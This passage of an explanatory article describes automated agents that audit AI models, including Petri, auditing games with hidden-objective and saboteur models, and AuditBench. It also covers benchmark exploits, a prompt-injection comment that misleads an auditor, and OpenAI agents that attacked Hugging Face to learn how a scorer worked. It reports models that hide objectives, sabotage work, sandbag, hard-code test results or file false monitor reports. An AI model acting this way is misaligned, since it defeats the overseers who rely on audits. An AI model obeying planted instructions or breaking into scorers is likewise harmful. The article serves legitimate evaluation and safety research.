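# Automated agents that audit AI models: repeatability, budgets, evidence, scoring and prompt injection

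## What is an automated auditing agent, and when can its report be relied on?

An automated auditing agent is a language model that investigates another AI model for hidden or unwanted behaviour and reports what it finds. AI companies and government institutes use these agents because there are far more situations worth testing than researchers can test by hand. Each test involves inventing a situation in which the model might misbehave, playing it out over many messages and reading the result. An agent can run hundreds of these tests in a few hours. The reliability of its report depends as much on the system around the agent as on the agent's skill.

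That machinery has four parts. The *auditor* is the language-model agent that plans and carries out the investigation. The *target* is the model under investigation, sometimes together with its tools and files. The *judge* is another model, which reads the *transcript* and scores it against a written rubric. The transcript is the ordered record of messages and tool calls in one run, where a tool call is a model's request that some program act for it, for instance by opening a file. The *harness* is ordinary software that passes messages between the other parts, enforces limits and writes the log.

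### From three agents to Petri

In July 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, presented three auditing agents. The first carried out open-ended investigations, using chat, searches of training data and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The second wrote and ran tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. The third held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and left a person to review the suspicious ones. Anthropic tried all three on models with planted faults, and the agents found the faults some of the time. The agents appealed partly because they were fast and partly because their audits could be repeated. A human team can attempt such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can start any number of agents from the same blank state and compare the results.

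Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an open-source tool that made this kind of auditing publicly available. The 6 October release post, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), describes the tool and a pilot on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Version 2.0, released on 22 January 2026, added 70 scenarios and a partial remedy for a problem that affects all such testing: capable models often recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target receives them. On Claude models, the classifier and a set of rewritten scenarios together cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 47.3%.

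Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported on 8 May that Anthropic had transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, as version 3.0 came out. The new version splits auditor and target into components that users can change separately. Anthropic, which has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, said the transfer was meant to keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others would accept its results as neutral. The choice of auditor and judge models also matters, and changing who maintains the software doesn't settle it. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. GPT-5, as a judge, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

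Petri runs on *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models, which dates from May 2024. Inspect divides every evaluation into a dataset of samples, a solver that works on each sample and a scorer that grades the outcome. In Petri, the scenarios are the dataset, the conversation between auditor and target takes the place of the solver, and the judge is the scorer. Inspect also supplies much of the rest of the harness, including connections to different companies' models, limits on a run, log files and a log viewer.

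### A company with a suspicion

In an invented example, a logistics company has licensed a coding assistant. Its engineers notice that new code keeps using a message-queue library (a package that programs use to pass messages to one another) from one supplier, Halden, although two free libraries would work equally well. The assistant may favour Halden's library, or the library may simply be the best known. The company decides to have the assistant audited.

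Such a suspicion would be plausible. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), an empirical study of code generation, found that models prefer certain providers' services and can replace the service in a user's code with one they prefer. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour companies they have ties to. They built 20 programming scenarios, each solvable with several companies' services, and gave them to ten models with a tie to one of those companies and three models without. They then measured how much more often each tied model chose its company's services than the untied models did. Six of the ten showed a statistically significant excess, the largest being 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents on ten-file projects, the excess reached 39.2 points.

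The logistics company should copy the subtraction. In one messaging task, every model except Amazon's chose Google's service, so a Google model's choice of that service was not evidence of favouritism. For the same reason, the company can't detect favouritism just by counting how often the assistant picks Halden. It also needs to know how often an assistant with no tie to Halden makes the same choice.

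### One audit, from seed to score

A Petri audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario or suspicion. The company might write, "Ask the target to add order notifications to a small web shop, leave the choice of library open, and see whether it picks Halden's and what reason it gives." Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, but a suspicion this specific needs a new one. It helps to make the seed concrete. Anthropic found that current models are weak at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing and much better at filling in one that a person has sketched.

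The auditor builds a scenario from the seed. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, it first writes a system message, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user message. It then declares the tools the target may use and writes the opening message from the supposed user. The tools are fictional, so when the target calls one to read a file, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as the result. The auditor also invents the web shop, its code and the developer who wants notifications by Friday. The target receives only this material, without the seed or the auditor's plan.

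The auditor and target then take turns. The auditor reads the target's latest output, prepares the next user message or tool result, and hands control back to the target. This repeats until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. The harness automatically corrects some of the auditor's mistakes. For example, if the auditor prepares a message but doesn't hand over control, the harness inserts the missing step, as Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* documents.

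The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something different. Suppose the target picks Halden's library in its sixth response. The auditor can return to the point just before that response and ask again, this time mentioning the two free alternatives. The target has no record of the abandoned branch, but the auditor keeps everything it learned there. If the target still picks Halden's, the company has evidence that the target didn't just overlook the alternatives, which a single question couldn't have shown. According to Anthropic, early auditors made poor use of rollbacks, responding to refusals by asking again in much the same way or adding pressure, until the developers rewrote the auditors' instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks.

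A coding assistant is hard to audit this way for two reasons. Anthropic warned that an auditor may fail to simulate the output of complex software, and a software project is full of such output. The default target is also a bare model with an invented system message, whereas the company licensed a finished product. Version 3.0 offers an add-on named Dish for the second problem. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, Dish runs a real coding scaffold, the software wrapped around the model, in an isolated environment with its own system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still makes up most of the results those tools return, so the target is editing a project that doesn't exist.

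When the conversation ends, the judge receives the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, with every message numbered. It gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy or concerning behaviour in general, and users can add their own. The company would add one for unexplained preference for a supplier. On most dimensions, a higher score is worse. The judge cites message numbers in its written justifications, so readers can check a score against the transcript. In the original design, Anthropic had the judge extract quotations before writing its assessment, because judges invented fewer details that way.

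### Why the audit's own scores come first

Some of the judge's dimensions assess the audit itself rather than the target's behaviour. One flags an auditor that never set up a coherent scenario, another flags conversations that looped, and a third rates how realistic the setup was. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these scores first, along with the score for whether the target recognised that it was being tested.

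On most dimensions 1 is the good end of the scale, but an audit in which nothing happened can also earn a 1. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the auditor wrote out its tool calls as plain text, so the harness had nothing to execute and no audit took place. The run received a score at the floor of the scale, as a well-behaved target would have. According to Meridian Labs, the judge writes a justification for each dimension with a score above 1, so a score of 1, the result a company most hopes for, comes without cited messages of its own.

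Broken audits can be common when the auditor model is badly suited to the role. When Anthropic tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor, it behaved as though it were the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts. Meridian Labs has since added a warning for audits that end without any successful turn by the target. The warning doesn't cover audits that only partly fail, so detecting those depends on the quality scores.

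Those scores come from the same judge reading the same transcript, so they are useful only as a filter. Scores also vary between judges and between readings by the same judge. Slater and colleagues measured moderate agreement on behaviour scores among their three judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 (1 means perfect agreement). In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the scores from two readings of the same transcript by the same judge correlated at roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic cautioned that absolute scores are rarely useful, although relative scores are generally informative. Meridian Labs likewise advises users to look at the differences between runs and to keep the rubric fixed across them.

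A fixed rubric doesn't by itself make audit scores comparable. Slater and colleagues kept the behaviours and rubrics the same and changed only what the auditor had to read. When the auditor could draw on an open-source codebase, scores for reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks) fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairings were already at the bottom of the scale. When the auditor had transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same rise. The researchers found no consistent effect for the two other behaviours they tried, so nobody can predict which way a score for supplier preference would move. But a company that gives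 the auditor its own repository halfway through a series of audits shouldn't compare the scores from before and after.

### Five ways to a wrong conclusion

Good quality scores make it less likely that an audit broke down, but they offer little protection against an audit that ran smoothly and reached a wrong conclusion. The company could reach a wrong conclusion in at least five ways, each of which produces a report that looks sound.

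A single audit can reach the wrong conclusion by chance. Suppose the assistant picks Halden's library 60% of the time, an impartial assistant would pick it a third of the time, and the audit contains three independent choices. In about 6 audits out of 100, the biased assistant would avoid Halden all three times and the company would clear it. In about 4 out of 100, an impartial assistant would pick Halden all three times and the company would conclude that it was biased. The company needs repeated runs, with conditions recorded well enough for someone else to repeat the audit, and a result that shows how much the runs varied.

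**An exhausted budget** can make a report unreliable. A *budget* is the fixed limit on the tokens (the units of text that models read and write), turns, time or money that one audit may use. If the auditor uses 26 of its 30 turns to set up the web shop, it has only four left for the question the company is paying to have answered. A result of "no preference found" is then very weak evidence that the model has no preference. The report must include the budget and how the auditor used it, and its conclusions must not go beyond what a search of that size can support.

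Before relying on the auditor, the company tries it on a test copy of the assistant that has been trained to favour Halden. The *answer key*, the true description of the planted behaviour, is in a configuration file that the auditor can open. The auditor names Halden within two turns, and the company concludes that it is an excellent investigator, although the test has only shown that it can find the answer in a file. Whoever scores an auditor needs to keep the answers, and anything that gives them away, out of its reach.

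Petri writes its logs to an ordinary folder by default. Someone at the assistant's vendor with access to that folder could delete the four worst transcripts out of twenty and change a score from 8 to 3. Every remaining citation would still lead to a genuine message, so a reader who checked them all would find nothing wrong. The company needs a record in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion.

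To make the scenario realistic, the company lets the auditor read its actual repository. One file contains a comment that management has approved the choice of queue library and that automated reviewers should record no preference. The auditor complies. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in text it was meant to treat as data. The judge may also comply when it reads the same comment in the transcript. The harness has to stop text in the audited material from steering either model, and limit the damage when it fails to.

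## How can an auditor be scored against an answer it has not seen?

The logistics company can't tell from its own audit how good its auditor is, because nobody there knows whether the coding assistant favours Halden. To measure an auditor, somebody has to know the right answer beforehand. Researchers arrange this with an *auditing game*. One group trains or instructs a model to behave in some unwanted way and writes an answer key describing the behaviour. The auditor investigates the model without seeing the answer key. A scorer, either a person or another model, then compares the auditor's report with the key and decides whether the auditor found the behaviour.

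Four human teams were the first to play the auditing game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which they investigated a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had taught the model about the mistakes made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and had then trained it to exploit those mistakes and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could run the same game, but a newer auditor may have seen the answer in its training data.

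### The July 2025 agents

Of the three agents that Anthropic presented in July 2025, the investigator had the most open-ended task. It played the hidden-objective game and won 13% of the time in single runs. In one run it suspected and then confirmed that the model recommended bottled water too often, but to win, it had to work out the objective behind that habit. Anthropic found that the investigator tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

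Even the pooled system probably missed some correct answers that were in the reports it combined. The combining agent started from ten reports, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on this work (Boyer, 2025). If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of finding the correct answer, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. Runs of the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the gap between 75% and the pooled system's 42% suggests that choosing the right hypothesis was a separate problem.

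The second agent wrote tests, and a run succeeded if its test could tell a model with the planted behaviour from a model without it. 88% of runs succeeded. Anthropic traced most of the failures to a few subtle or rare behaviours, which Boyer lists as self-promotion, writing code that only passes the given tests, and deliberately poor research. The agent knew what it was looking for, so the 88% doesn't measure how well it would discover an unknown fault. Its task is closer to what the logistics company needs, since the company already suspects a particular fault. But a slight preference for one supplier looks more like self-promotion than like the behaviours the agent tested well.

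The third agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to Boyer, it made two attempts at each of 255 seed instructions, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. The score depends on whether the planted behaviour appeared in those conversations. A person without the answer key would still have to read them and recognise the behaviour.

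Anthropic acknowledged that the investigator's figures were weakened because its researchers had developed the agent in the same game they used to test it. Each time developers change an agent's instructions because a run went badly, they fit it slightly more closely to the model they are testing it on, even if they never show it the answer. Anthropic took precautions against this but accepted that the results might be unrepresentative. On an unfamiliar model, the agent is more likely to score below 13% and 42% than above them. Both figures also come from a single target, so they can't show how much an auditor's success depends on the behaviour it is looking for.

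### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single target with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular trigger. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

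The team planted each behaviour in two ways. The first was to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour and half of which were ordinary. The second was to train it only on descriptions of the behaviour, using 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it.

In the March 2026 announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations confessed to their planted behaviour in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents in response to about 51%. A model that confesses is too easy a test for an auditor, so the team had an automated attacker extract confessions and another model rewrite them to remove whatever revealed the behaviour. The team then trained the targets against confession in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a target learned to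 imitate the rewritten answers. The other was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which used the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO worked better, reducing confession rates to between 1% and 2% in the March figures. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession.

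The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. The harness stopped it after it had generated 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, and prompted it to reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. A classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the guesses with the answer key and decided whether any captured the behaviour, under instructions to reject vague ones. The team ran the auditor 16 times on every target in every set-up, so each percentage in the table is based on 896 runs.

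| Auditor's tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the target out of its usual role. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there. "Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the results to the auditor. Without that help, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below plain chat. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern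 to the target's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to make honest answers more likely.

Average success rates hide large differences between targets. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised fine-tuning against confession and in 82.6% after KTO. These models make up half the targets, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and then with KTO, and on these no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The same auditor would have had a much lower overall success rate on a benchmark with a larger share of these targets.

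The 30.9% result for Petri measures how well an auditor does after reading about audits that mostly looked for something else. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's first version with its 106 stock seeds, most of which concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and gave the auditor summaries of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. Few of the 14 behaviours have much to do with sabotage. The summaries did help the auditor find one behaviour that tends to emerge over several messages, deferring to users who are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 of 64 with plain chat. The summaries made results worse for a model that withholds information to protect animals, where the auditor succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with plain chat.

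### Do the development models count?

The caveat about Anthropic's investigator also applies to AuditBench, in a milder form. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the results include those 12. They cover six behaviours, each planted in both ways, and all 12 were trained not to confess through supervised fine-tuning. Animal welfare and deference to users are two of the six behaviours. Each has 64 runs, 16 on each of the four models with that behaviour, and the team had used two of those four models for tuning.

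This can't explain the best tool's lead. The 12 models make up 21% of the benchmark, so scaffolded text completion would have to beat plain chat by 105 points on them for those models alone to produce the 22.5-point gap, and the largest possible difference is 100. The tool also scored 82.6% on models outside the development set, although six of the 14 behaviours had appeared in that set.

Tuning on the development models is a bigger concern for the white-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal activations. These tools helped most clearly on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Six of the 14 models in that group were used in development, and a gain of 16 points on those six with none on the other eight would account for the whole improvement. Tuning probably isn't the full explanation,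 since the team also tuned on six models trained on conversations, and the white-box tools brought almost no gain in that group. But one of the paper's two showcase examples is also a development model, a target sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor's success on it rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks internal activity down into features that people can label. A separate average for the eight behaviours not used in development would better show how these tools perform on new ones.

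### Why good tools did not help the auditor

The team also tested each tool without an auditor, by running it on fixed inputs and having a model judge whether the output pointed towards the planted behaviour. Several tools did well on that test but did not help, or did harm, when an auditor had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

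Part of the explanation is that auditors often didn't use the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never called it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but auditors with the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. When auditors had prefilling, they often started the target's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway, so they learned nothing new. The helper model improved the results because it did this part of the work for them.

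Tools also led auditors away from methods that would have worked. Auditors that had read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri that auditors with plain chat almost never raised, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Honesty steering did more damage, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditors investigated these false confessions.

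An auditor may fail to draw the right conclusion even when it has good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming formats, and the auditors responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. They never tested for hard-coding. Another model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries explicitly described its rising enthusiasm, but the auditors attributed it to sycophancy.

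This is a reason to score the whole auditor, including its tools and judgement, instead of scoring the tools alone and assuming the auditor will use them well. The gap may shrink, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable auditor may need less help.

### What ten guesses do to the score

A run counts as a success if any of its guesses matches the answer key, and wrong guesses don't lower the score. The auditor's instructions state that the target has a planted behaviour, encourage the auditor to finish with close to ten candidates and advise against deleting the less certain ones. Suppose the logistics company tries such an auditor on a test copy of its assistant that favours Halden. The auditor reports that the assistant flatters its users, invents citations, writes weak tests, prefers Halden's library and does six other things. The run counts as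 a success because the guess about Halden matches the key, but an engineer without the key can't tell which of the ten guesses to believe.

The 58.0% is the share of runs in which the right answer was somewhere on the auditor's list of ten guesses. If each successful list contained exactly one correct guess, the auditor would name the behaviour in 5.8% of runs by picking a guess at random, and in 58.0% if it could always tell which guess was best. The published figure is compatible with both rates and anything in between.

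An auditor can also earn credit for a list of ten without investigating the model. Flattery, deference to users and self-promotion are among the 14 behaviours, and anyone who knows language models might list them as likely faults. An auditor that submitted those three every time, worded precisely enough for the scorer, would succeed on 12 of the 56 models, or 21%.

These problems make the absolute figures hard to interpret, but they don't much affect the comparison between tools, because every tool set gets the same ten guesses. Researchers could fix most of the problem with little extra work. They could ask the auditor to rank its guesses, then score the first one separately. They could also collect lists of guesses from an auditor that has never had access to the target and count how many of those lists the scorer accepts.

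### When the answer key is wrong

A good report can fail because the answer key misdescribes the target, sometimes because the target shows the planted behaviour only weakly or rarely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 targets showed their planted behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did, but a model can pass that check and still show the behaviour rarely.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 AuditBench models from a second set, built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and much more often than unmodified Qwen did. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that difference had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed. An auditor that reported nothing unusual in the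 other six might have described them accurately, but a scorer using the answer key would still have failed it.

A target can also have faults that aren't in the answer key, and an auditor that correctly reports one gets no credit for it. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first round of audits, and in 20.3% of them the target ran on past the end of its answer and made up the user's reply. Almost all of these targets were KTO models. The cause was an error in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The targets may still have faults inherited from Llama, and the team accepts that this complicates the scoring.

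### False alarms and control models

Every target in AuditBench has an added behaviour to find, so an auditor that accuses every model isn't penalised. Such an auditor would be useless to a company whose assistant may well be impartial. Scoring should therefore include the false positive rate, which is how often the auditor reports a fault in a model that doesn't have it. Measuring this requires control models without the added behaviour, and an auditor that doesn't know which models are the controls. Unmodified models are the obvious choice, but it also helps to include models that have had some harmless extra training, because otherwise the auditor might only be detecting that a target has had extra training.

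False alarms can be common. In *RSI Control* (2026), an auditing model flagged 36% of benign runs and named the planted objective in a third of the runs that had one. The rarer the fault, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If ten of 100 coding assistants favoured a supplier, and an auditor flagged 60% of those ten and 36% of the other 90, it would flag six biased assistants and about 32 impartial ones. Roughly five in six of its alarms would be false.

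Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure and included controls. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They called these saboteurs overt because they hadn't trained the models to evade an audit. The controls were two benign models, the original internal model and a version of it with extra training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

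The team ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five models, using about 700 seeds and producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent would have done much worse on its own. Its summary report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had nearly always flagged the evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when the system averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. For the logistics company, this means somebody should read those transcripts even when the overall report shows no problems.

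An auditor can also look better or worse at catching the same saboteurs depending on how well the benign control models behave. Both controls misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, and the researcher considered it suspicious but found no second example. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the controls had behaved as well as the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

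Coin tosses would label all five models correctly once in 32 attempts, so the result is fair evidence that the procedure works better than guessing. It is very weak evidence about false alarms, because only two of the models were benign. A procedure that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time, and one that flagged 78% of them would do so about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 benign models out of 59. More transcripts from the same two models wouldn't help much, because the open question is how the procedure treats other benign models. The two are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated controls would.

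The detection side has the same problem on a smaller scale. The auditor caught all three saboteurs, but a procedure with a 37% detection rate would do that about one time in 20. The three were also easy cases in some respects, because they sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to detect if it only does slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes.

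### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

All these scores come from faults that researchers planted. The main argument for planting faults is that there is often no alternative. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, and that other influences on the model's behaviour are hard to control. Researchers can't calculate what share of a model's faults an auditor missed without knowing what those faults are. Planting also lets them vary one thing at a time. AuditBench could show that KTO makes a target harder to audit only because it included the same behaviour with and without KTO.

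A fault can also be planted without including examples of it in the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* includes a model trained only on examples in which the user is right and the model agrees. The model becomes sycophantic and also agrees with users who are wrong. Other models in the paper learn to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task. Faults that arise as a side effect of training are probably closer to what an auditor would find in practice, but writing an exact answer key for them is harder.

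Some evidence suggests that success on planted faults carries over to production models. Anthropic used its red-teaming agent in the audit of Claude Opus 4, where it found real behaviours, including conversations that tended to drift into spiritual themes. According to Boyer's notes on the investigator's use on production models, it found that a model would generate harmful content but missed subtler problems such as blackmail. Neither result can be turned into a success rate, because there is no full list of a production model's faults to score against.

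The objection to planted behaviours is that planting them leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or concealing a secret word. By comparing a model's activations before and after this training, an agent could infer the subject of the training far better than by questioning the model. An auditor that uses these traces is detecting the narrow training, and a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such distinct traces.

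AuditBench's own results fit this worry, since two of its tools recovered something about how the team had planted the behaviour. Text completion worked best on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are also plain text. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's part, exposed the model that flatters Anthropic researchers because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their saboteurs. Some of these models made incriminating statements when the auditor supplied the start of their answers, but this technique may only work on models that have had this kind of training.

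Some researchers are trying to build better test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results from models with planted faults depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural a model's activations look before using it as a test case. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of these models, because nobody knows which kind is closest to a future model with a real fault.

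Another option is to use faults that nobody planted. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* collects cases in which models seem to underperform on their own (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance). These cases are more natural than planted ones but less extreme, and the paper recommends testing on both kinds because it isn't clear whether being natural or being extreme matters more. The effects are small and not always consistent, and some may have causes other than sandbagging, so the scorer can't be sure what the right answer is.

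## How do answer keys and scorers leak, and what keeps them apart from the agent?

An auditor's score means something only if the auditor had to investigate the target to get it. There are four common ways to score well without investigating. The auditor may be able to read the answer key or the scoring code. The scorer may rely on something the auditor can write, such as a results file. The answer may be in the auditor's training data or in a public document it can look up. And developers may adjust the auditor against the same cases so often that its score keeps rising without any improvement in its skill.

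All of this can happen with an honest auditor. The logistics company's auditor found Halden's name in a configuration file just by reading files the company had left open to it.

### Readable answers and writable scores

The best evidence about exposed answers and scorers comes from benchmarks for agents that write code or operate a computer. These benchmarks are set up much like an auditing game, in that an agent works in a closed environment, submits a result and receives a score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated agent that audits these benchmarks.

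BenchJack works in three stages. First, it reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where material from the tested agent reaches the scorer. It then checks the code for eight classes of flaw that the researchers identified from earlier incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program that gets the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions that an ordinary tested agent would have. Anyone can check the result by running the exploit and looking at the score.

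All eight classes of flaw could also occur in an auditing game:

| Class of flaw | What it could look like when scoring an auditor |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | The auditor can change files that the scorer uses |
| Answers shipped with the test | The answer key is in a folder or public repository that the auditor can open |
| Agent's input runs as code in the scorer | The scorer executes part of the auditor's report |
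| Instructions aimed at a judge model | The report contains text that the judge obeys |
| Weak text matching | A long list of common faults matches the key by accident |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crashed or empty audit counts as a pass |
| Reliance on untrusted output | The scorer accepts a results file that the auditor could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The auditor has administrator rights or internet access that it doesn't need |

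Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, and it produced a working exploit for every one. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. On AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, it scored below 90%. These exploits are better evidence than BenchJack's list of 219 distinct flaws, because that count comes from the agent's own records and includes some flaws that can't be exploited on their own.

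Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The worst were shared environments and reliance on untrusted output, each a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks. They are so damaging because an agent that can control the reported result doesn't need to know anything about the individual tasks. Ordinary agents also take such shortcuts without help from BenchJack. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got about a quarter of its correct answers on one benchmark by copying solutions from the project's saved history.

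The team had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and the patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Some of the others ran the agent and the scorer in the same process, and patches could not separate the two without a redesign. The team continued with four benchmarks that had sounder designs. Within three rounds of patching and attacking, the exploitable share was below 10% on all four and had reached zero on two, OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack ran on only one coding agent, so a more capable agent might still find exploits in those two.

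Anyone who builds an auditing game should therefore decide where the scorer will run before writing any cases. The researchers' checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions includes an easy test, which is to run an agent that returns empty answers and see whether it earns points on any task. The logistics company could submit an empty report and a report about a different model, and confirm that the scorer fails both.

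### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Agents may attack another company's systems to learn how a scorer works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They hoped that records of other runs would show them how the scoring was done, and some of their existing beliefs about it were wrong.

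A scorer should run outside the agent's environment, on a machine the agent can't reach over the network, using credentials stored where the agent can't read them. Records of past runs need the same protection as the answer key, because they show what earned points before. It's also unwise to rely on keeping the scoring code secret. A scorer is much safer if an agent that reads all of its code still can't change the result or see the answers.

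An agent given an impossible task can score only by cheating, so the task rewards the behaviour that the evaluators want to prevent. In an auditing game, the task is impossible when the target doesn't show the behaviour listed in its answer key. Checking each target for that behaviour before use removes a reason to attack the scorer.

### Answers in the training data

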